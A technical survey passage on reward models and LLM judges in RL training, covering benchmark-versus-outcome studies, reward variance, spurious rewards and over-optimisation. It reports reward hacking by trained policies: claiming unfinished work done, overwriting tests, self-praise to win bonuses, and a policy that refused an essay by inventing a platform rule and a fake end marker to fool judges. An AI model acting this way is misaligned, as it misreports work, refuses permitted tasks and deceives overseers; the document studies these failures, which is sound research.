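A verifier gives correct trajectories an average reward of $R$ and wrong ones an average of $F$. If its errors are random, training still favours correct behaviour as long as $R$ is larger than $F$, and a larger difference gives a clearer signal. In AgentRewardBench the difference was 0.52 for the rules and 0.70 for the GPT-4o judge. By this measure the judge is the better reward for reinforcement learning, but the rules are better for filtering a dataset because a smaller share of the trajectories they accept are failures. Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision for both purposes, which is reasonable if the errors follow a pattern.

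Reward errors on agent tasks usually follow a pattern, and the pattern determines what the agent learns. False positives reinforce a particular way of failing. An agent rewarded for putting cereal in the cart and reporting a purchase learns to stop before the payment page. If a judge accepts a false claim that a filter is active, the agent learns to write confident summaries of work it has not done. Tests that cover only the reported problem let a coding agent break other code without losing reward. Once an agent finds such a shortcut, it can use it on many tasks, so a false-positive rate that was small before training can grow.

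False negatives are often less dangerous than false positives, but they can also shape behaviour. When an agent is trained only on accepted trajectories, a wrongly rejected success is missing from the data. The judge in CUA-Universe rejected 25 successes, which left Shi and colleagues with less data but didn't teach their agent anything false. In GRPO, however, a rejection counts against the behaviour. Suppose 8 of 16 answers name the right national park, but only 4 match the exact string that the rule requires, because the other 4 add a sentence telling the user which city the answer refers to. The 4 that match get an advantage of +1.73. The other 4 correct answers get −0.58, the same as the 8 wrong ones, so the agent learns to leave out the added sentence.

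When a test rejects every correct solution except the one its author had in mind, all attempts fail in most GRPO groups, and the agent learns nothing from them. If one attempt does pass, the agent may have guessed an unstated detail or reproduced the original patch from memory, and GRPO reinforces that attempt strongly because it is the only success in its group.

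## Whether closer agreement produces a better trained model

Developers usually choose between rewards by comparing how closely each agrees with human labels. This assumes the reward that agrees most closely will train the best policy. To test the assumption, a team has to train one policy per reward, keep everything else the same and have people judge the results, which costs far more than running a benchmark.

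### Nine reward models, one starting model

Frick and colleagues ran such a test in September 2024 with nine of the reward models in their benchmark, PPE. The starting model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring answer was labelled "chosen" and the answer at a randomly drawn rank was labelled "rejected". The drawn rank was the same for all nine reward models. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward model's 8,000 pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained models, the starting model and two other Llama models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

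| Reward model | Votes matched in PPE | Spearman correlation with the human ranking of 20 models | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *None (starting model)* | | | 1178 |
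| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The scores have margins of error of about 10 points. The best trained model scored 38 points higher than the starting model, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two. It came within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times its size. Four of the nine trained models scored no higher than the starting model, so voters noticed no improvement from training on those rewards.

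Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted these results best, with a Pearson correlation that Frick and colleagues report as 0.77. (The overall accuracies in the table give 0.71.) With only nine reward models, this figure is very imprecise. The usual way to get a 95% interval is to transform the correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which gives 1.02, then add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{9-3} = 0.80$ and transform the ends back. The interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect.

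Much of the correlation also depends on the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracy and the best results. Without them, the correlation in the table falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Frick and colleagues compared 74 combinations of measure and prompt category, so the best one probably looks somewhat better than it is.

How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matched the human ranking did not predict the results. The correlation between that agreement and the Arena scores in the table is −0.05, though the interval is again wide, from about −0.7 to 0.6. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the human ranking almost perfectly and produced no improvement, while OffsetBias matched it least and produced a gain of 22 points. This makes sense because both answers in each training pair came from the same model, so the reward model did not have to compare different chatbots. Scores on the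 original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

Accuracy in a reward model's weaker prompt categories predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which the reward is weak. This explanation is plausible, but nine data points are too few to distinguish the two correlations. It also fits this experiment less well than it would fit online training, because DPO used a fixed set of pairs, so the policy could not search for outputs that the reward overrates.

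When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, such as length and formatting, the scores' correlation with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlation with accuracy on questions with checkable answers did not change. So some of the apparent benefit of agreeing with voters may have come from learning the style they like.

### The same rewards in best-of-N and in PPO

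Malik and colleagues ran two larger experiments with RewardBench 2, but measured the results with automated benchmarks instead of human votes. In the first, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had only been through imitation training. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average score of its chosen answers across seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. This figure is much more precise than PPE's because the sample is larger.

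This result may not hold for stronger policies. The researchers also generated answers with three better models, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward made little difference. They used the weaker model because its answers varied more in quality.

The second experiment used PPO to train the same model with 17 different reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table gives the range of scores in each group.

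| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, decent scores | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Bad reward models clearly harmed the policies trained on them, but above a score of about 50 on RewardBench 2, a better reward model no longer produced a better policy. Among the nine decent reward models, benchmark scores correlated at about 0.7 with best-of-16 results and about −0.3 with PPO results. Over all 17, the correlation with PPO results is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the single worst reward model. Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained some of the poor reward models on reversed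 preferences, and a developer could probably reject those without a benchmark.

The plateau might partly reflect the tests, which measure skills such as mathematics and coding. An 8-billion-parameter policy may reach its limit on these with any decent reward. The researchers also reported each policy's best checkpoint, which hides differences in how long a reward remains useful. Human voters might still have seen a difference between the nine policies.

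The loss from mismatched lineages is harder to dismiss. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and were also the best at choosing among the starting policy's answers. In PPO, they raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine decent reward models built on Tulu models. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

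The Llama-based reward models were very good at picking the starting policy's best answers, so poor ranking of those answers cannot explain the loss in performance. Either their agreement got worse as the policy changed, or something other than ranking matters in PPO. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. This could pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's habits, but they did not test whether it caused the loss.

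Shared lineage between the reward model and the policy does not explain PPE's results, where a reward model from the InternLM family improved a Llama policy and one based on Llama 3.1 did not. PPE used DPO, in which the reward model only labels pairs of outputs before training. A mismatch in lineage may matter more in methods such as PPO, where the reward model scores new outputs throughout training. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the model itself.

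### How much accuracy should help

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied misled evaluators) used reward models in place of human judges to avoid the cost. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the "true" standard, with the other nine as imperfect rewards, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much a policy trained on the imperfect reward improved by the true standard, then divided that by the improvement from training on the true standard directly.

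Accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Rewards with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. Accuracy also predicted best-of-N better than PPO in RewardBench 2, but the gap there was much larger.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect in the simplest case, in which the reward equals true quality plus independent random noise and both follow a normal distribution. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward and true quality, pairwise accuracy is

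$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

and best-of-N achieves a share $\rho$ of the improvement that a perfect reward would give. An accuracy of 60% achieves 31% of the possible improvement, 70% achieves 59%, 80% achieves 81% and 90% achieves 95%. Each further gain in accuracy thus brings less improvement, which could contribute to a plateau among decent rewards.

The measured results included outliers that this formula does not predict. The formula assumes random errors, so it understates the loss from systematic errors such as a length bias.

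The choice of test pairs affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one, while for best-of-N, comparing a middling answer with a poor one worked better. This is probably because PPO pushed the policy further, so the reward had to distinguish between answers that were already good. A developer planning a long training run should therefore include many good answers in the validation set, not just pairs with one obvious failure.

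Taking the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction. This is probably only weak evidence against the advice to validate on on-policy outputs, because the ten reward models differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong. A reward model with more wrong labels was probably worse on all kinds of output, so almost any set of answers would show that it was worse. Reward models from different developers can be good on different kinds of output, so the source of the test answers matters much more when comparing them.

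### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points in its training, which gave them versions that differed in accuracy, from 64% to 77% for factuality, for example. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

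The weakness of this study is that reward models, not people, scored the policies. The three models had accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, about the same as the most accurate rewards under test. They may therefore have given higher scores to policies trained on rewards that shared their mistakes.

Choosing the best result from a large grid also favours moderately accurate reward models. If ten reward models are equally good for training and the results are noisy, the most accurate will come first only one time in ten. The winner will usually be one of the others, most of which have moderate accuracy. To show that moderate accuracy has a real advantage, Chen and colleagues would have needed both repeated runs at each level of accuracy and human judgements of the final answers.

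Their measurements suggest that the variation in a reward model's scores might also matter. On relevance, the most successful reward model gave higher and more varied scores than the most accurate one. On completeness, its scores were also more varied but lower on average, while on factuality they were less varied. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, and there is a mathematical reason why that distance should affect training.

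### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues proved that a reward can put every pair of outputs in the right order and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. The argument starts from the size of each update. In the simplest kind of policy, every output $y$ has its own adjustable score, and the policy turns these scores into probabilities $\pi(y)$. The push that training gives to the score of output $y$ is

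$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar{r}\bigr),$$

where $r(y)$ is the output's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. The push is small if the reward is close to the average, however correct the ranking. It is also small if the policy almost never produces the output. A reward that separates only improbable outputs therefore has little effect.

*Reward variance* is the variance of the rewards across the outputs that the current policy produces for one prompt. When it is low, updates to the policy are small, and Razin and colleagues show that they cannot grow quickly during training. The time needed to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

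In the following example, a policy gives a good, a fair and a poor answer with equal probability. Reward A orders all three pairs correctly. Reward B wrongly puts the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 67%.

| Answer | True quality | Reward A | Push from A | Reward B | Push from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | +0.007 | 1.0 | +0.200 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.133 |
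| Poor | 0.0 | 0.48 | −0.007 | 0.2 | −0.067 |

At the start of training, the policy's average true quality rises 20 times as fast under reward B. B misjudges the two worse answers, but it raises the probability of the good answer much faster. This advantage disappears in best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth, so the results are not direct evidence about human judgement. In PPE, ArmoRM matched only 60.6% of human votes. They trained five reward models on preferences relabelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of training prompts whose answers came from the policy. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but moved the scores closer together.

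| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' outputs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true score much more slowly than the less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models raised it more than ArmoRM did. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where improvement under the trained reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Across the six rewards, true improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with the average of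 variance and accuracy.

The negative correlation for accuracy comes from including the artificial reward. Among the five trained reward models, those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's outputs, so we can't tell from them which of the two properties helped. Validating a reward model on other models' outputs is risky, since the one that was most accurate on those outputs was the least accurate on the policy's own.

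High variance does not guarantee a good reward either. In another experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true score to rise with it. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, as the theory predicts.

### Whether normalising the rewards removes the problem

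GRPO's division by the standard deviation ought to help a reward whose scores are too close together. If a group in the example contains each answer once, the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 under reward A, and +1.39, −0.93 and −0.46 under reward B. With these advantages, true quality rises about a third faster under A, the accurate reward, than under B.

This works only if the small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. Suppose the scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, as they might if an LLM judge produced them. The errors hardly affect B, whose scores are far apart. Under A, the errors are larger than the differences between the answers, and the correlation between reward and true quality within a group falls from 1 to about 0.48. GRPO then magnifies the errors along with the real differences.

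Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale before training, but they adjusted each reward model's scores as a whole, not separately for each group of answers. A reward model could therefore still score most of a policy's answers to a prompt almost equally. In preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the pattern, which they suggest is because the noise in the updates grows too. Their main experiments used RLOO, a method that subtracts an average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They used GRPO to repeat the comparison of different starting policies, but not the test of the squeezed reward.

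For a deterministic reward model, GRPO should therefore remove most of the slowdown within a group. For a noisy judge, a developer can score the same answers several times and compare how much scores vary between answers with how much they vary when one answer is rescored. If the two are similar, normalisation mostly amplifies noise, and the judge needs a finer scale or several averaged scores.

### Improvement from random rewards

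A policy can also improve when the reward has nothing to do with quality. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29.1. Spurious rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

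Random rewards should have no effect on average, since each output is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one. The paper attributes the gain to clipping, the rule by which GRPO limits the size of an update. Clipping affects probable and improbable outputs differently, and here it strengthened habits the model already had. One habit was reasoning by writing code, which became more common during training and tended to accompany correct answers. Clipping could not help a model in this way if the model had no useful habit to strengthen.

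*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had already seen many of the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often complete a MATH-500 problem word for word from its first 60%. The researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not. Both explanations may be partly right, since random updates could make a model more likely to use a good habit or to recall a memorised answer.

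These results concern mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and do not show that random rewards would make a chatbot more helpful. But they weaken the common argument that a new reward works because scores rose after training on it. If a developer trains a Qwen model on a new reward and the model's mathematics score rises by 15 points, the reward may have contributed nothing. To find out, the developer needs a control run with random rewards, a second model family and test problems newer than the models.

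### Comparing candidate rewards in a pilot run

Since benchmark scores predict training results unevenly, a developer with two or three good candidate rewards should train a small policy on each before choosing. The pilot should start from the same model as the full run and use the same training method, because a reward that works well in best-of-N can fail in PPO. Adding a run with random rewards shows how much of the improvement comes from training itself rather than the information in the reward.

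People should then compare the resulting policies blind. If one policy would win 55% of votes against another, a test needs about 800 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 54% win rate, it needs about 1,200. Most of the differences in PPE were this small or smaller, so 100 votes per comparison in a pilot would be enough to identify a harmful reward but not to choose reliably between two decent ones.

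## Why agreement falls as training proceeds

Developers usually measure how well a reward agrees with people on outputs produced before training. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward overrates them. The policy's later outputs therefore contain more of whatever the reward overrates. If this goes far enough, the reward keeps rising while quality as people would judge it falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

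### The simplest case

The simplest case is the one that Wen, Lou and colleagues worked out, in which the reward is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. If the reward $R$ and quality $Q$ are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho$, the average quality among outputs with a reward of $r$ is

$$E[Q \mid R = r] = \rho r.$$

The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If $\rho$ is 0.5, best-of-16 therefore raises the reward by 1.77 standard deviations but quality by only 0.88. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 3.24 and 1.62, so the shortfall grows but quality keeps improving.

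Quality rises less than reward because selection favours outputs whose reward errors happen to be positive. A correlation of 0.5 means that the error has three times the variance of quality, since $\rho^2 = 1/(1+3)$. If reward and quality are measured in the same units, only a quarter of any gain in reward is a gain in quality.

Agreement is also lower among the highest-scoring outputs, because their rewards span a narrower range. In the top sixteenth by reward, the correlation between reward and quality is only about 0.22, even if the policy has not learned to exploit the reward.

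In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. If the developer maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best possible policy multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With normally distributed rewards, this raises the average reward by $1/\lambda$ at a KL divergence of $1/(2\lambda^2)$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gains are

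$$\Delta R = \sqrt{2}\,d, \qquad \Delta Q = \rho\sqrt{2}\,d.$$

In this model, if reward and quality have a correlation of 0.5, training to a KL divergence of 8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) raises the reward by 4 standard deviations and quality by 2. The correlation across the trained policy's outputs is still 0.5. So if quality starts to fall, or agreement drops in a random sample of those outputs, the reward's errors must differ from those in the model.

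### Errors with heavy tails

Agreement may fall because extreme errors in the reward are more common than under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as $x$ grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better in quality.

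These policies very rarely produce an output that the reward hugely overrates. Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of an output that the reward overrates by 1,000 points. Raising that chance to 1 in 100 adds about 10 points to the average reward and 0.08 nats to the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the policy also has a one-in-a-trillion chance of an output overrated by a million points, raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 10 points but only 0.00015 nats. A KL penalty therefore does little to stop such a policy, and nearly all of its outputs are the same as before. Under a normal distribution, by contrast, a gain of 10 standard deviations requires 50 nats.

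A small validation sample can easily miss errors of this kind. Suppose an LLM judge scores quality perfectly, except that one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 100 points. A random sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no such phrase, in which case the judge appears flawless. The table shows the resulting quality under best-of-N, in standard deviations above the starting average.

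| N | Quality with a perfect reward | Chance of picking an output with the phrase | Quality with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% | 1.37 |

Sampling 1,000 outputs gives worse results than sampling 16. The error has a maximum, so it is not strictly heavy-tailed, but the effect is similar over this range. Reinforcement learning could make results even worse because it can make the phrase common, while sampling depends on the phrase appearing by chance.

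Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models. The rewards that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for texts with unusually high rewards found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

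This is some reassurance about ordinary reward models, although the two models are old and a light-tailed reward only suggests light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice. Rewards with a maximum score cannot have heavy tails. But the judges and rubrics in the 2026 experiments described below had maximum scores, and policies still exploited them.

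### Outputs on which nobody measured the correlation

A reward's correlation with quality depends on the outputs it is measured on, and can be completely different on others. Suppose a reward increases with length, while quality peaks at 300 words and falls with the square of the distance from that peak. If the starting policy's answers are spread evenly between 100 and 300 words, the reward correlates with quality at 0.97. Once training has pushed the answers to between 300 and 500 words, the correlation is −0.97. Average quality has by then risen to a peak and fallen back to its starting level. Samples from the starting policy could not have revealed the problem, because none of its answers were longer than 300 words.

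A reward like this is a correlated proxy, meaning it tracks quality on the outputs the policy produces at first. A KL penalty slows the policy's move to new outputs regardless of whether the reward still works on them. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed in 2024 that penalising changes in action probabilities can be ineffective. They propose penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each state instead.

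The difference matters for agents because one action can change the whole result. Suppose a coding agent has a 1% chance of overwriting a test file at one of its 100 steps, and training raises this to 50%. The KL divergence over the whole trajectory is only 1.6 nats, less than that of best-of-16 sampling. But half of the trajectories now end with a test that doesn't show whether the code works, so a measure based on the final state of the files would change a lot.

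### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gain in quality depends on the distance $d$ from the starting policy. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models with PPO or best-of-N and scored the results with the gold model.

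The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N and for reinforcement learning, respectively, these formulas fitted the data well:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The term $\alpha d$ is the straight line from the simplest case, and the term with $\beta$ describes the additional loss that eventually bends the curve down. (The formula for reinforcement learning does not hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.)

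The derivative is zero at the peak, so $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-N and $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$ for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

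The KL divergence of best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would be at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats, or about 147 samples. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but over-optimised no more than a small one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same gain, so the KL divergence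 at which one method peaks can't be used to predict where the other will peak.

No people judged the final outputs, so the curves show how a small reward model's scores diverge from those of a larger model of the same kind. The gold model also labelled every pair consistently, unlike human raters. Curves of the same general shape have nevertheless appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. It is less clear how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this, and treats the amount of data and the distance from the starting policy as two separate budgets.

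### Judges that reason before scoring

Newer LLM judges often write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this prevents over-optimisation. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained small judges from the Qwen3 family to reproduce its scores, then used each one as the reward in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. The table gives each small judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 738 examples.

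| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 0.86 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.86 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.89 | Keep rising |

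Agreement before training did not predict the outcome. The policy trained by the judge with the highest agreement still over-optimised, and two judges that both had an agreement of 0.86 led to opposite results. Most policies trained by judges without reasoning ended up with near-maximum scores from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. In a smaller experiment with judges that compared pairs of answers, a judge without reasoning matched the gold judge on 90% of pairs, but the policy it trained still over-optimised severely.

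The outputs behind the last two rows are worse than their scores suggest. When a user asked for 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, a Llama policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a marker to suggest that its answer had ended, added a note praising the refusal and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected from the Llama policy. They tried to fix the gold judge's instructions, but it still gave these outputs high scores.

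The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, the same policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The policies trained from two other starting models did much worse there.

In this study, models gave the final scores, and the only human check was the researchers' own reading. That check reverses the apparent result, since a made-up refusal doesn't help anyone who wants an essay. The small judges had copied the gold judge's reasoning, so they probably copied its blind spots too, and a policy that learned to fool the small judges could also fool the gold judge. The same could happen in any experiment that uses a stronger model as the standard.

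### Rubrics with known and unknown flaws

It is hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting an ordinary judge, because nobody knows all of the judge's biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding a known bias. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 points if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on the total score, using four features and two datasets, VerInstruct (which tests instruction following) and HealthBench.

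The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The table lists them with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means good answers were more likely than poor ones to have the feature.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
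| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner when it was already more common in good answers. In the two settings where the policy did not exploit the feature, the feature was rare for that kind of task. Training on quality makes a feature of good answers more common, and the bonus then reinforces it further. Validation at the start of training can miss a bias towards such a feature, because the bias does little harm to agreement at that point. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly, and the features also differ in how easily the policy can produce them.

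Training with the rubric alone raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. For VerInstruct, the bonus lowered the score on a separate test of instruction following from 31.7 to 23.7. That policy's score on Arena-Hard, an LLM-judged benchmark, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

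The researchers measured quality during training with the rubric judge, itself a language model, without the bonus. Two of them scored outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows how a policy finds an existing flaw, but it provides little evidence of how often real rubrics fail, because the researchers put the flaw there and made the bonus large.

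Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied graders with their natural errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b to apply the rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same criteria to the policy's outputs. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1%.

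Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Some credits appear by chance because the policy's answers vary between checkpoints, so the increase is more informative than the starting level. With GPT-4o mini, most of the newly learned credits were eventually wrong, despite 83% agreement on all criteria.

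Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied something it had to state, or covered a related topic without making the required claim. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end of training.

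Even with the stronger grader, the rubric itself was a problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of these rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

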